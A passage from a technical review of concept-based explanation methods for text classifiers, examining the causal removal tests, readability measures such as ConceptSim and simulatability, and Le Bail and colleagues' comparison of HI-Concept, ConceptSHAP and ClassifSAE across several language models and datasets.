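Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues against the first premise. Most causal tests of neural networks treat an event as depending on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. When two causes are each enough on their own, which philosophers call overdetermination, the event depends on neither in this sense, and a test that removes one at a time misses both.

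Suppose a review contains harsh words and a rating of 2/10. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if at least one of these concepts is present and 0.30 if neither is. Removing either concept alone has zero impact because the other remains, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.65. Low impact is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a concept.

Shapley values avoid this problem, because they would give each of the two concepts half the credit. Researchers can also remove groups of concepts, as Le Bail and colleagues did for each news topic, but 20 concepts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The causality loss makes the problem harder to notice because it rewards concepts that can't replace each other. HI-Concept may therefore under-represent backup evidence that the classifier uses.

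Later layers of a network can also compensate for something missing in an earlier one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists this "self-repair" among the complications for methods that rely on downstream effects. It is probably a smaller concern for concepts from the penultimate layer, because little of the network comes after it.

### Removal from the reconstruction

The second premise matters because HI-Concept never changes h. It removes the concept from the input to g, and g may then change parts of ĥ unrelated to the concept's direction.

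Suppose that ψ uses only one number in h, the verdict s, which is −1 for unfavourable reviews and +1 for favourable ones. A second number, which ψ ignores, indicates whether the review contains "hot". Suppose also that 95% of reviews with "hot" are unfavourable and 95% of those without it are favourable. An extraction method that finds only the "hot" direction can still recover 95% of the labels, because g learns to output "unfavourable" when the concept is active and "favourable" otherwise. Setting the concept's activation to zero changes g's output from "unfavourable" to "favourable" for every review that contains the word. Removing the "hot" direction from h itself leaves s the same, so none of ψ's labels change.

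In this example, the weather concept has a large impact on ψ(ĥ) although the classifier doesn't use it. The squared-error term doesn't prevent this, because the average verdict is −0.9 when the concept is active, so g minimises the error by giving a strongly negative verdict. Training would normally favour a concept for the verdict itself, because that would recover every label. But impact alone can't distinguish a feature the classifier uses from one that only occurs alongside it, which is the distinction HI-Concept was designed to make.

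One way to check whether a concept's effect comes from g is to subtract the concept from the original hidden state h and pass the result, h − (h · c)c for a concept vector c of length one, to ψ. If the concept changes ψ(ĥ) but has no effect in this test, the change may come from g. Zhao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

A related objection is that training could teach g to exaggerate the effect of removing a concept. The causality loss does include g's parameters, but freezing g in the second half of training prevents that exaggeration. The loss can still move the concept vectors to wherever zeroing a concept changes g's output most. Le Bail and colleagues say they expected HI-Concept to score well on removal measures because its training objective includes a proxy for them.

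### What zero stands for

Whether a value of zero means the concept is absent depends on the method. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider setting a unit to zero principled only if zero is its default value, as it is in sparse autoencoders. Zero is also the default for the thresholded activations of ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept. In PCA, zero normally marks the average text. A component that runs from blame to praise would be zero for a lukewarm review, so setting it to zero doesn't remove the subject of quality.

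Even with a threshold, the result can depend on an arbitrary default. If a text has only one active concept, removing it leaves g with only zeros, and ψ assigns the same label to every such text. If that label is "negative", removing a lone concept for praise always changes the label, while removing a lone concept for blame never does, even if the classifier relies on both equally.

The remaining activations may also form a combination that never occurs in real texts, such as a basketball story with "NBA" active and "sport" inactive. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric version of this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all real hidden states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, including the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r)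 gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin.

Grant and colleagues tested three common techniques, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and found that the altered hidden states differed more from natural ones than natural ones did from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the techniques invalid. A change doesn't undermine claims about the output if it has no effect on the later layers. But it can mislead if it activates a part of the network that real inputs leave dormant, because the output may then change for a reason that never applies in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites one study that demonstrated such dormant pathways and another that disputed how common they are.

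The T5 results suggest that unnatural hidden states affected HI-Concept's own evaluation. In an insertion test, Zhao and colleagues set all activations to zero and then restored the concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. They expected accuracy to improve gradually and say only HI-Concept showed this consistently. But for T5 on AG News, HI-Concept recovered 0% of the labels with up to five concepts, 50% with six and 99% with seven or more. With five or fewer, T5 probably wasn't naming a topic.

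In the same setting, removing a single concept changed accuracy by 72 percentage points on average. A concept specific to sport should mainly affect the quarter of stories that are about sport. The larger effect suggests that many removals made ĥ unusable for T5 instead of removing one idea from it.

Zhao and colleagues include the squared-error loss to keep hidden states meaningful after a concept is removed. According to AI Singapore's summary, a network trained to rebuild h learns how real hidden states arise, so changing one of its inputs becomes a valid experiment. High recovery accuracy offers some further support, since it shows that ψ can use g's output, as does the fact that g was trained on many texts in which a given concept was inactive. But the squared error and recovery accuracy both describe ĥ before the removal. On T5, HI-Concept recovered 99% of the labels with all its concepts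 in place but still failed when some were missing. A better check would compare ĥ₋ⱼ with the hidden states of real texts that lack concept j.

Researchers can also replace a concept's activation with a value other than zero, such as its average activation or its activation on another text. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes a method called optimal ablation, which uses the value that causes the least distortion.

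### Average and conditional effects

Impact, as Zhao and colleagues measure it, is an average over all texts, including those on which the concept is inactive. The effect on those texts is always zero, so

average effect = activation rate × effect on texts where the concept is active.

Le Bail and colleagues call the second factor the conditional effect. Both quantities have counterparts in medical and social research, where the average treatment effect covers a whole population and the average treatment effect on the treated covers only people who received the treatment.

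The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test set has 1,000 news stories, and a classifier has one concept for tennis and another for common newspaper phrases.

| | Tennis | Newspaper phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which the concept is active | 50 (5%) | 600 (60%) |
| Labels that change after removal | 40 | 60 |
| Average label-flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Conditional label-flip rate | 80% | 10% |

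The newspaper phrases have the larger average effect, but the tennis concept explains much better why the classifier labelled a particular tennis story Sports.

HI-Concept's causality loss also adds up changes over all texts, so it favours concepts that are active often. The method's higher impact on BERT could therefore reflect more frequent activation, stronger effects or both. Zhao and colleagues don't report activation rates, and they used a lower threshold for HI-Concept than for ConceptSHAP. In Le Bail and colleagues' later comparison, HI-Concept had the highest conditional label-flip rate for six of seven classifiers, so frequent activation can't be the whole explanation.

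Conditional effects are unreliable for very rare concepts. If a concept is active on only two test texts, its conditional label-flip rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

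## Human readability and how it is tested

A removal test can show that removing concept 7 changes a story's label from Sports to World, but it doesn't show what concept 7 stands for. To find out, someone has to name the concept from some of the texts that activate it, then check whether the name fits the others.

### How a direction gets a name

The simplest way to name a concept is to read the texts that activate it most strongly, but this can produce too narrow a name because weaker activations may have a different subject. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the individual tokens of a BERT classifier for AG News. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly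 to the verb "shuttled".

Short extracts can also mislead, because a token's hidden state depends on the rest of the text. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that an extract may not produce the same activation when tested on its own.

Word lists and word clouds summarise more texts at once. Le Bail and colleagues join up to 500 of a concept's most active texts into one document and size each word by TF-IDF, a weight that is high for words common in that document and rare elsewhere. This loses word order. The third film-review concept of Yeh and colleagues has "like", "love" and "good" among its frequent words, but one of its nearest phrases is "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate". A cloud containing "tennis" and "oil" also looks the same whether every story mentions both words or half the stories mention one and half the other.

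Token attributions show which words raised the activation in a single text. They can reveal a cue such as a news-agency mark, but the reader still has to compare many texts to find out what those texts have in common.

A language model can also write the name. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure, which is to show the model some texts with high activations and some with low ones, and ask what only the first group has in common. In one example, a feature from speeches in the US Congress is labelled "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". All seven extracts printed beside the label contain "action" or a form of "do", so a label about those words would fit them equally well. Le Bail and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two keywords based on a concept's 20 most active texts. If a concept is active on 10% of the 7,600 AG News test stories, those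 20 texts are less than 3% of the 760 stories that activate it.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of texts on which a concept is active that contain the idea in its name. Recall is the share of texts containing the idea on which the concept is active. Suppose 40 of 1,000 news stories are about tennis, and a "tennis" concept is active on 50 stories, 30 of which are about tennis. Its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. The concept misses ten tennis stories, so a reader can't take an inactive concept as proof that the idea is absent.

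Precision and recall both depend on the concept's name. If all 50 stories are about sport, and the collection has 250 sports stories, renaming the concept "sport" raises its precision to 100% and lowers its recall to 20%. The broader name would score better on a test of precision alone. Le Bail and colleagues still focus on precision, because measuring recall requires someone to mark every text that contains the idea.

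A language model can do this marking on a sample. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a language model designed to have few active neurons. In its test, GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then uses only that description to sort 20 new examples, 10 on which the neuron is active and 10 on which it is inactive. Guessing would score 0.5. Descriptions of 100 neurons in the sparse model scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

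This test counts both kinds of error, but using equal numbers of active and silent examples hides when a name is too broad. In the example above, the name "sport" fits all 50 active stories and 200 of the 950 silent ones. In a test with 10 active and 10 silent stories, the name would be wrong about two silent stories on average and score about 0.9, despite a recall of 20%.

The choice of active examples also matters. *Sparse Transformer* samples them in proportion to their activation, so weak activations appear less often. The earlier *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also scored names on randomly chosen extracts alone, to test whether a name based on the strongest activations explained the whole range of activations.

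### Two studies with people

Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP with 20 people, using their artificial images, whose labels depended on five of 15 shapes. For each of a method's five concepts, participants saw the ten nearest images and chose the shape that the images most clearly shared. Each person judged two of the five methods, so eight people judged each method. The table gives the average number of relevant shapes that participants identified and the average number of answers that matched the most common answer. ACE is an earlier method that clusters pieces of images.

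| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE, square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE, image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

With ACE, participants mostly agreed with one another but found only about three of the five relevant shapes. The other concepts must have shown irrelevant shapes or repeated a relevant one. People can therefore agree on what a concept means even if the classifier's task doesn't depend on it.

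The study is not evidence about how readable text concepts are. Participants chose from a list of 15 shapes, and each shape was either in an image or not. A person reading phrases from film reviews has no such list, and Yeh and colleagues did not ask anyone to name their text concepts.

Zhao and colleagues used text, but they tested the importance of words. They showed annotators 100 AG News stories, each with BERT's predicted label, and asked for up to three words that had most caused the prediction. Two of the four annotators, all PhD students in AI-related fields, answered each question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For one business story about Google, both annotators chose "devalued" and "shares", but one added "price" and the other "google".

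The researchers then scored each chosen word by taking the text's three strongest concepts, multiplying each one's activation by the word's importance to that concept, and adding the results. The average score was 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP.

The annotators never saw a concept, so the result doesn't show whether HI-Concept's concepts are easy to name. They also didn't know what BERT had relied on, and could only pick words that made the label plausible to them. If BERT relied on a news-agency mark, an accurate explanation could score badly. Zhao and colleagues report no average for the words that nobody chose, so HI-Concept may give higher scores to words in general.

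### From word lists to sentence similarity

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) approximated a concept's readability by the coherence of the patterns that most activate it. They also tested whether such measures were reliable and valid. They warn that topic coherence is an imperfect measure and leaves out other aspects of readability, such as meaningfulness. They had a language model rate only 200 concepts, because each concept cost about a dollar to rate.

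According to Le Bail and colleagues, Li's group found that cosine similarity agreed well with human annotations. Le Bail and colleagues built their own measure, ConceptSim, on it:

ConceptSim(j) = average of cos(e(s), e(s′)) over all pairs of texts s and s′ on which concept j is active.

Here e(s) is the vector that a separate sentence encoder produces for the whole text. The encoder is a small model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

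The measure first needs a cutoff for "active". Suppose a concept's activations on six texts are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The clustering step tries every way of cutting this ordered list in two and adds up the squared distances from each group's mean. Cutting after 0.7 gives 0.025, while cutting after 0.8 gives 0.33 and cutting after 0.1 gives 0.39. The first three texts therefore count as active:

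- A: "Roddick wins in straight sets"
- B: "Williams reaches the final"
- C: "Tennis shoe maker reports record sales"

If the encoder gives similarities of 0.60 for A and B, 0.30 for A and C, and 0.20 for B and C, ConceptSim is their average, 0.37. If C's activation were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the best cut would fall after 0.8 and leave only A and B. ConceptSim would then rise to 0.60, even though the encoder's similarities would be the same.

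Le Bail and colleagues score a whole method by averaging its concepts' scores, weighting each concept by its number of pairs. This prevents a concept that is active on a few near-identical texts from raising the average, but it gives common concepts far more weight than rare ones. A concept that is active on 400 texts has 79,800 pairs, while one that is active on 40 has 780. If 19 concepts that are each active on 40 texts score 0.5 and one that is active on 400 scores 0.1, the method's score is only 0.16.

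Their second measure, SentenceSim, lists the five most active concepts for each text, then averages the encoder's similarity over pairs of texts that share exactly k of them. If the concepts are meaningful, the average should rise with k. But a text has only about two active ClassifSAE concepts, so the rest of its list must be concepts with weak activations or none.

### What ConceptSim rewards

A concept that is active on every text scores the dataset's average similarity, because its score is averaged over every pair of texts. ICA's concepts are all active on every text, and they score close to the average on all four datasets. A method should therefore at least beat the dataset's average, which is about 0.06 on AG News and 0.30 on IMDB.

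A concept that only repeats the label can score far above the average. Suppose two AG News stories have an average similarity of 0.15 if they share a topic and 0.03 if they don't. The average over all pairs is then (0.15 + 3 × 0.03)/4, or 0.06. A concept that is active on all the Sports stories and no others scores 0.15, two and a half times the average. Scoring one such concept per class would show how far a method improves on the labels, but Le Bail and colleagues don't report this score.

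The measure also depends on whether the encoder captures the idea that the texts share. Sarcastic reviews of a war film, a cartoon and a cookery documentary may activate a real concept for sarcasm, but an encoder that mainly compares subjects will rate them as dissimilar. The same problem arises with concepts for negation or questions. This may be why scores hardly vary on IMDB, where every combination of method and classifier falls between 0.29 and 0.32. On AG News the scores range from 0.06 to 0.16.

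ConceptSim doesn't measure recall either, so a concept that is active on only half of the stories about oil prices can score as well as one active on all of them.

### Predicting the classifier from its explanations

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the classifier will do, a property called simulatability. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models in place of people so that they could run 24,560 experimental settings. Each test has three phases:

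1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some settings, a list of the important concepts for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some settings, the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's labels for new texts without any explanation, because an explanation there could give the label away.

The score is the share of labels predicted correctly. The test covers the concept vectors and their names together, so a good vector with a bad name can fail. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked highest overall among the extraction methods.

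*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) broadly reproduced the ranking but found that the simulators could score well without the explanations. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had mislabelled, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. A simulator that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so it shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors on them. For some of those errors, the true label may be debatable, as with the Olympic basketball stories.

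Explanations usually raised the scores slightly, but they did not help with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four simulators. The quality of the concepts sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that separates biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's concept for dentists included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another method gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulator could not easily predict the labels without them.

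*ConSim* tried to prevent such guessing by replacing the class names with "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on. Poché and colleagues (2026) tested this with a baseline that uses the class names themselves as concepts. The simulator can in effect learn from these that Class_0 means "surgeon", and then classify the texts by itself. This baseline beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend that future tests include this baseline, more of the classifier's errors and several simulators.

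They also compared two ways of naming concepts. In five of six kinds of prompt, lists of the words that most activated a concept led to better predictions than names written by a language model.

### Features of untrained networks

A readable feature might reflect regularities in the texts rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the readability and reconstruction scores were similar to those from trained models.

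A likely reason is that a random network still receives real words. Its hidden states can differ between texts with and without "tennis", and a feature that responds to this difference is easy to name. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that features matter to a network's computation. They recommend using random networks as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

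Their experiments did not use classifiers fine-tuned on labelled texts, so they don't show how ClassifSAE or HI-Concept would perform on an untrained network. Neither Le Bail and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a control with an untrained network. If concepts from an untrained classifier reached the same ConceptSim as those from a trained one, the score would mostly reflect the dataset.

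### A tool for examining errors

Even when features have good names, a user can't read thousands of them. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, an interactive tool that ranks features by their relationship to a classifier's predictions and mistakes. Their autoencoder for AG News has 6,144 features, and eight are active on each token, so a 50-token story can activate up to 400 features.

For each feature, the tool collects the texts that activate it and counts how many have each combination of true and predicted label. A user looking for technology stories mistaken for business news can rank features by the share of these texts with that error. If a feature is active on 200 stories and the classifier makes this mistake on 60 of them, the share is 30%. The user can then read extracts, test new text, and see how the predicted probabilities vary with the feature's activation.

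Five PhD students who study interpretability each explored the AG News classifier for half an hour. They generally found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. But they asked to see whole texts, because they couldn't always tell from a short extract whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. They also wanted to see all the features active on one text. Some doubted the quality of the autoencoder, because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour with new examples.

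The rankings treat weak and strong activations alike, so a feature's error rate may come largely from texts that don't fit its name. They also measure only correlation, because SAEfarer doesn't remove features to test whether they cause the mistakes.

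## Measured trade-offs between recovery, influence and readability

Le Bail and colleagues measured recovery, influence, readability and sparsity on the same classifiers, so their results show what each method loses when it does well on one property. Their paper came out in 2025, and a revised version appeared in the Findings of EACL in March 2026.

### How the comparison worked

The comparison covers five methods, seven classifiers and four datasets, for a total of 140 runs. The methods are ICA, ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept, a plain TopK sparse autoencoder and ClassifSAE. Each was set to extract 20 concepts from a layer near the output. ICA and the plain autoencoder learn from the hidden states alone, while the other three also use the classifier's predictions. Every run used random seed 42, so the results don't show how much they would vary with a different seed.

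Le Bail and colleagues tuned the settings to improve influence and readability while keeping recovery accuracy above 80%. They left most settings of ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept at recommended values. They developed both ClassifSAE and ConceptSim, the readability measure. They also compare the methods' activation rates, which ClassifSAE's loss penalises above 10%. An independent team might have tuned the older methods more thoroughly, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

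### The joint classifier in ClassifSAE

A plain sparse autoencoder learns only to rebuild hidden states, so the information that decides the label may be spread over hundreds of its features. A researcher who wants 20 concepts has to pick them after training. For the plain autoencoder, Le Bail and colleagues picked them by training a logistic regression classifier on the learned features.

ClassifSAE makes the choice during training. For each text, one training step works as follows:

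1. The autoencoder computes its features from h and keeps the ten largest.
2. The decoder rebuilds ĥ from all ten.
3. A small linear classifier receives only the features in a reserved subset and predicts the label that the language model gave the text.
4. The program adds up the losses and adjusts the autoencoder and the linear classifier together.

The full loss is

L = 0.01 L_SAE + 1 · L_class + 0.01 L_sparse,

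where L_SAE is the reconstruction loss, L_class is the cross-entropy of the linear classifier and L_sparse is the penalty on common features. With these weights, the label matters far more than the reconstruction. An autoencoder whose ĥ was no better than the mean hidden state would have a normalised squared error of 1, which adds only 0.01 to the loss. The linear classifier adds the same amount when it gives the right label a probability of 99%.

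Recovery accuracy depends on the label that ψ computes from ĥ when ĥ is rebuilt from the subset alone, a path that ClassifSAE's loss never trains directly. The linear classifier, which isn't used in this measurement, could predict the label from tiny activations by giving them large weights, but the same activations might have no effect on ψ's output when passed through ĥ. Recovery accuracy therefore tests ClassifSAE on something it wasn't directly trained to do, whereas ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept train on the output of ψ.

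### Average results

The table shows averages over the four datasets for three of the seven classifiers. Influence is the conditional label-flip rate. ConceptSim is standardised, so 0 is the average similarity of two texts from the dataset and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Classifier | Method | Recovery accuracy | Influence | ConceptSim | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
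| | ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 37.6% |
| | HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39.2% |
| | Plain autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20.4% |
| | ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | ICA | 99.5% | 3.1% | 0.01 | 100% |
| | ConceptSHAP | 96.1% | 2.9% | 0.26 | 32.4% |
| | HI-Concept | 99.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 | 59.1% |
| | Plain autoencoder | 94.5% | 9.0% | 0.15 | 35.5% |
| | ClassifSAE | 97.1% | 12.0% | 0.47 | 9.7% |
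| Llama | ICA | 93.6% | 3.7% | 0.04 | 100% |
| | ConceptSHAP | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 | 25.1% |
| | HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61.3% |
| | Plain autoencoder | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 41.9% |
| | ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10.1% |

HI-Concept has the best recovery of the four sparse methods on all seven classifiers, at 98.3% to 99.7%, compared with 95.9% to 98.4% for ClassifSAE. Their error rates differ proportionally more. On Pythia-1B, HI-Concept changes the label of 0.5% of texts and ClassifSAE changes 4.1%. ClassifSAE would explain about one in 25 Pythia-1B decisions with concepts that lead to a different label.

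HI-Concept also has the most influence on every classifier except Llama, where ClassifSAE reaches 17.56% and HI-Concept 7.30%. Le Bail and colleagues rank ClassifSAE second overall, although the plain autoencoder is slightly ahead of it on Mistral, at 11.60% to 11.30%.

HI-Concept's influence comes with lower readability and may be the cause of it. It has a lower ConceptSim than ConceptSHAP on all seven classifiers, and its average concept is active on 39% to 62% of texts. On Llama, about 12 of its concepts are active per text, compared with two for ClassifSAE. For the story about Lithuania's basketball win, which Pythia-1B classified as World, ClassifSAE's concepts pointed to the news-agency mark, while Le Bail and colleagues found nothing informative in the words behind HI-Concept's four strongest concepts.

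ClassifSAE has the highest average ConceptSim on six classifiers, but ConceptSHAP is slightly ahead on Llama. ClassifSAE's highest average is a modest 0.47, on GPT-J. If similarities followed a bell curve, a pair of texts 0.47 standard deviations above the mean would be more similar than about 68% of all pairs.

ICA recovers most labels but scores close to 0 on readability. A method can therefore easily achieve high recovery with concepts that mean little, at least this near the output, where a few directions can determine the label.

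### Differences between datasets

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table averages the published influence figures over the seven classifiers instead.

| Dataset | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | Plain autoencoder | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 7.5% | 34.2% | 4.2% | 19.8% |
| IMDB | 0.7% | 29.2% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| TweetEval Offensive | 0.3% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
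| TweetEval Sentiment | 5.2% | 14.0% | 10.1% | 14.3% |

HI-Concept's lead in influence comes from AG News and IMDB. On the two sets of tweets, ClassifSAE has slightly more influence, so a user with short, ambiguous texts has less reason to choose HI-Concept than the averages suggest. Across the 28 pairs of classifier and dataset, HI-Concept ranks first on 14, ClassifSAE on 10 and the plain autoencoder on 4.

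Some of HI-Concept's highest figures are hard to believe as descriptions of a classifier. On IMDB with GPT-J, its average concept is active on 73.9% of reviews, and removing it changes the label on 59.3% of those. If a concept is active on a share r of reviews and flips a share f of them, it flips rf of all reviews, which can't be less than r + f − 1. Adding this up over 20 concepts gives at least 20 × (0.739 + 0.593 − 1) = 6.6. In the average review, then, six or seven concepts would each reverse the verdict if removed alone. (This assumes that all 20 concepts count and that both figures define "active" in the same way.)

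HI-Concept's reconstruction network g may map many incomplete combinations of concepts to the opposite label, which the causality loss rewards. This is more likely than GPT-J being so finely balanced, since it labels 96.5% of these reviews correctly. Removing the same directions from the original hidden state would help test this explanation, but Le Bail and colleagues don't do so.

Readability also depends on the dataset. In Le Bail and colleagues' detailed results, ClassifSAE leads on ConceptSim in 22 of 28 pairs, although they write that it scored consistently higher on all of them. It leads on every classifier for AG News but on only four of seven for IMDB. ConceptSim hardly varies on IMDB, so those four leads are only 0.0001 to 0.0021 before standardising. Leads this small from a single seed are weak evidence for any ranking on IMDB.

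The plain autoencoder has a different problem on the largest models. On AG News with Mistral, its 20 selected features are each active in 49.93% of stories on average, which amounts to 9.99 active features per story. TopK allows only ten per story, so these 20 must account for nearly all activations in the dataset. Features this common can't separate narrow subjects, and the ConceptSim score of 0.0696 is barely above ICA's.

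On TweetEval Sentiment with Llama, the plain autoencoder recovers 70.50% of the labels, below the 80% limit. This run also has the autoencoder's highest influence, 28.8%. But ψ(ĥ) disagrees with the classifier on about three in ten tweets even before any removal, so a removal that changes ψ(ĥ) is weak evidence about the classifier. Without this run, the plain autoencoder's average influence on Llama falls from 16.0% to 11.9%.

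### What the two parts of ClassifSAE contribute

ClassifSAE adds a joint classifier and a penalty on common features to the plain autoencoder. Le Bail and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two additions on Pythia-1B with AG News, using autoencoders with 512, 2,048 and 4,096 features. They measured influence by the conditional change in probabilities rather than labels.

The version with neither the joint classifier nor the penalty did worst on both influence and readability at every autoencoder size. Adding the joint classifier mainly raised influence, more so in larger autoencoders, while the penalty mainly raised ConceptSim, the readability measure. The penalty alone gave the highest ConceptSim, so adding the classifier lowers readability somewhat. Le Bail and colleagues accept that loss because the combination gave the best overall balance.

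The main results show the combined effect for the same classifier and dataset. Compared with the plain autoencoder, ClassifSAE raises influence from 2.87% to 22.10%, ConceptSim from 0.1264 to 0.1412 and recovery from 98.89% to 99.43%, and lowers the activation rate from 26.40% to 8.11%. All four figures improve, so influence and readability do not always conflict in these methods, although the conflict may reappear once a method has made the easy improvements.

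### Training time

ClassifSAE also trained fastest of the three methods that Le Bail and colleagues timed on AG News with one NVIDIA A100 graphics card.

| Classifier | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9 min 10 s | 10 min 56 s | 2 min 34 s |
| GPT-J | 32 min 47 s | 55 min 41 s | 13 min 47 s |
| Llama | 45 min 38 s | 1 h 23 min 47 s | 14 min 8 s |

On Llama, ClassifSAE takes 83% less time than HI-Concept and 69% less than ConceptSHAP. Unlike ClassifSAE, the two older methods need to run the language model's last layers at every training step, and HI-Concept runs them again for each removal. The gap grows for concepts from earlier layers, because the older methods then run more of the model.

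These times cover a single training run. ConceptSHAP may need up to three, one for each threshold β that the search tries.

### ConceptSHAP on offensive tweets

ConceptSHAP's results on TweetEval Offensive show a possible trade-off between high and low thresholds. The rows are ordered from highest to lowest activation rate.

| Classifier | Activation rate | ConceptSim | Recovery accuracy | Influence |
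|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 46.83% | 0.2015 | 97.80% | 0.29% |
| BERT | 44.78% | 0.2049 | 97.00% | 0.06% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.04% | 0.2062 | 95.55% | 0.26% |
| GPT-J | 36.46% | 0.2128 | 95.19% | 0.23% |
| Pythia-1B | 24.95% | 0.2241 | 82.73% | 1.03% |
| Llama | 20.12% | 0.2279 | 92.08% | 0.03% |
| Mistral | 10.77% | 0.2433 | 89.88% | 0.02% |

ConceptSim rises with each drop in the activation rate. Recovery accuracy falls with the rate, except on Pythia-1B, where it is unusually low. Mistral's concepts activate about a quarter as often as BERT's and are noticeably more coherent, but its recovery accuracy is seven percentage points lower.

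This is only suggestive because the classifiers differ and Le Bail and colleagues do not give β for each run. The rule could have left β at 0.3 in every row, in which case the pattern would come from the hidden states of the seven models. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, since very common concepts can't score far above the dataset's average of about 0.21.

The last column shows that removing a ConceptSHAP concept hardly ever changes a label on this dataset, whether the concept is common or rare. Mistral's concepts are the most readable but have the least influence.

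### Two explanations for HI-Concept's dense activations

HI-Concept's causality loss and its low threshold could both contribute to its high activation rates. The loss rewards concepts that affect many texts, and a lower threshold by itself makes concepts active more often. HI-Concept ran with β = 0.05, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for ConceptSHAP. Le Bail and colleagues attribute HI-Concept's lower readability to its causal objective and don't discuss the threshold, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

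A third possible cause is that HI-Concept's loss contains a squared-error term for reconstructing the hidden state, which ConceptSHAP's loss lacks. Reconstructing the whole hidden state takes more information than recovering the label, and active concepts can supply that information.

The published figures show that a threshold of 0.05 does not always produce dense concepts. On AG News with DeBERTa, the rate is 25.93% for HI-Concept and 25.71% for ConceptSHAP. HI-Concept's average rate also rises from 39% on BERT to about 60% on the three largest models, although a fixed threshold is harder for a random direction to reach in a larger hidden state. Something about the large models' hidden states must contribute to the higher rates, perhaps a component that nearly all texts share.

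The threshold probably affects the measures to different degrees. ICA's rate of 100% suggests that the activation rate counts every nonzero activation. ConceptSim uses a separate cutoff that discards a concept's weaker activations, so a low β should distort ConceptSim less. If the influence measure counts weak activations, a low β would reduce HI-Concept's measured influence, because removing a weak activation usually changes little. HI-Concept's high result would then be an underestimate.

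Two more runs per classifier would resolve most of this uncertainty, one of ConceptSHAP with β = 0.05 and one of HI-Concept with the same β but no causality loss. Zhao and colleagues trained HI-Concept without the causality loss but measured only recovery and impact.

### ConceptSHAP concepts that may only repeat the label

ConceptSHAP's activation rates follow the pattern expected if each concept were active on exactly the texts with one predicted label and the concepts were divided evenly among the labels. The average rate would then be one divided by the number of labels, even if some labels were rarer than others, because the labels' shares of the texts add up to 1. Le Bail and colleagues do not comment on this pattern.

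| Dataset | Expected rate | BERT | DeBERTa | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | GPT-J | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 25% | 26% | 26% | 24% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 33% | 34% | 31% | 31% | 28% | 25% | 28% | 17% |
| IMDB | 50% | 46% | 43% | 49% | 49% | 44% | 28% | 43% |
| TweetEval Offensive | 50% | 45% | 47% | 44% | 25% | 36% | 11% | 20% |

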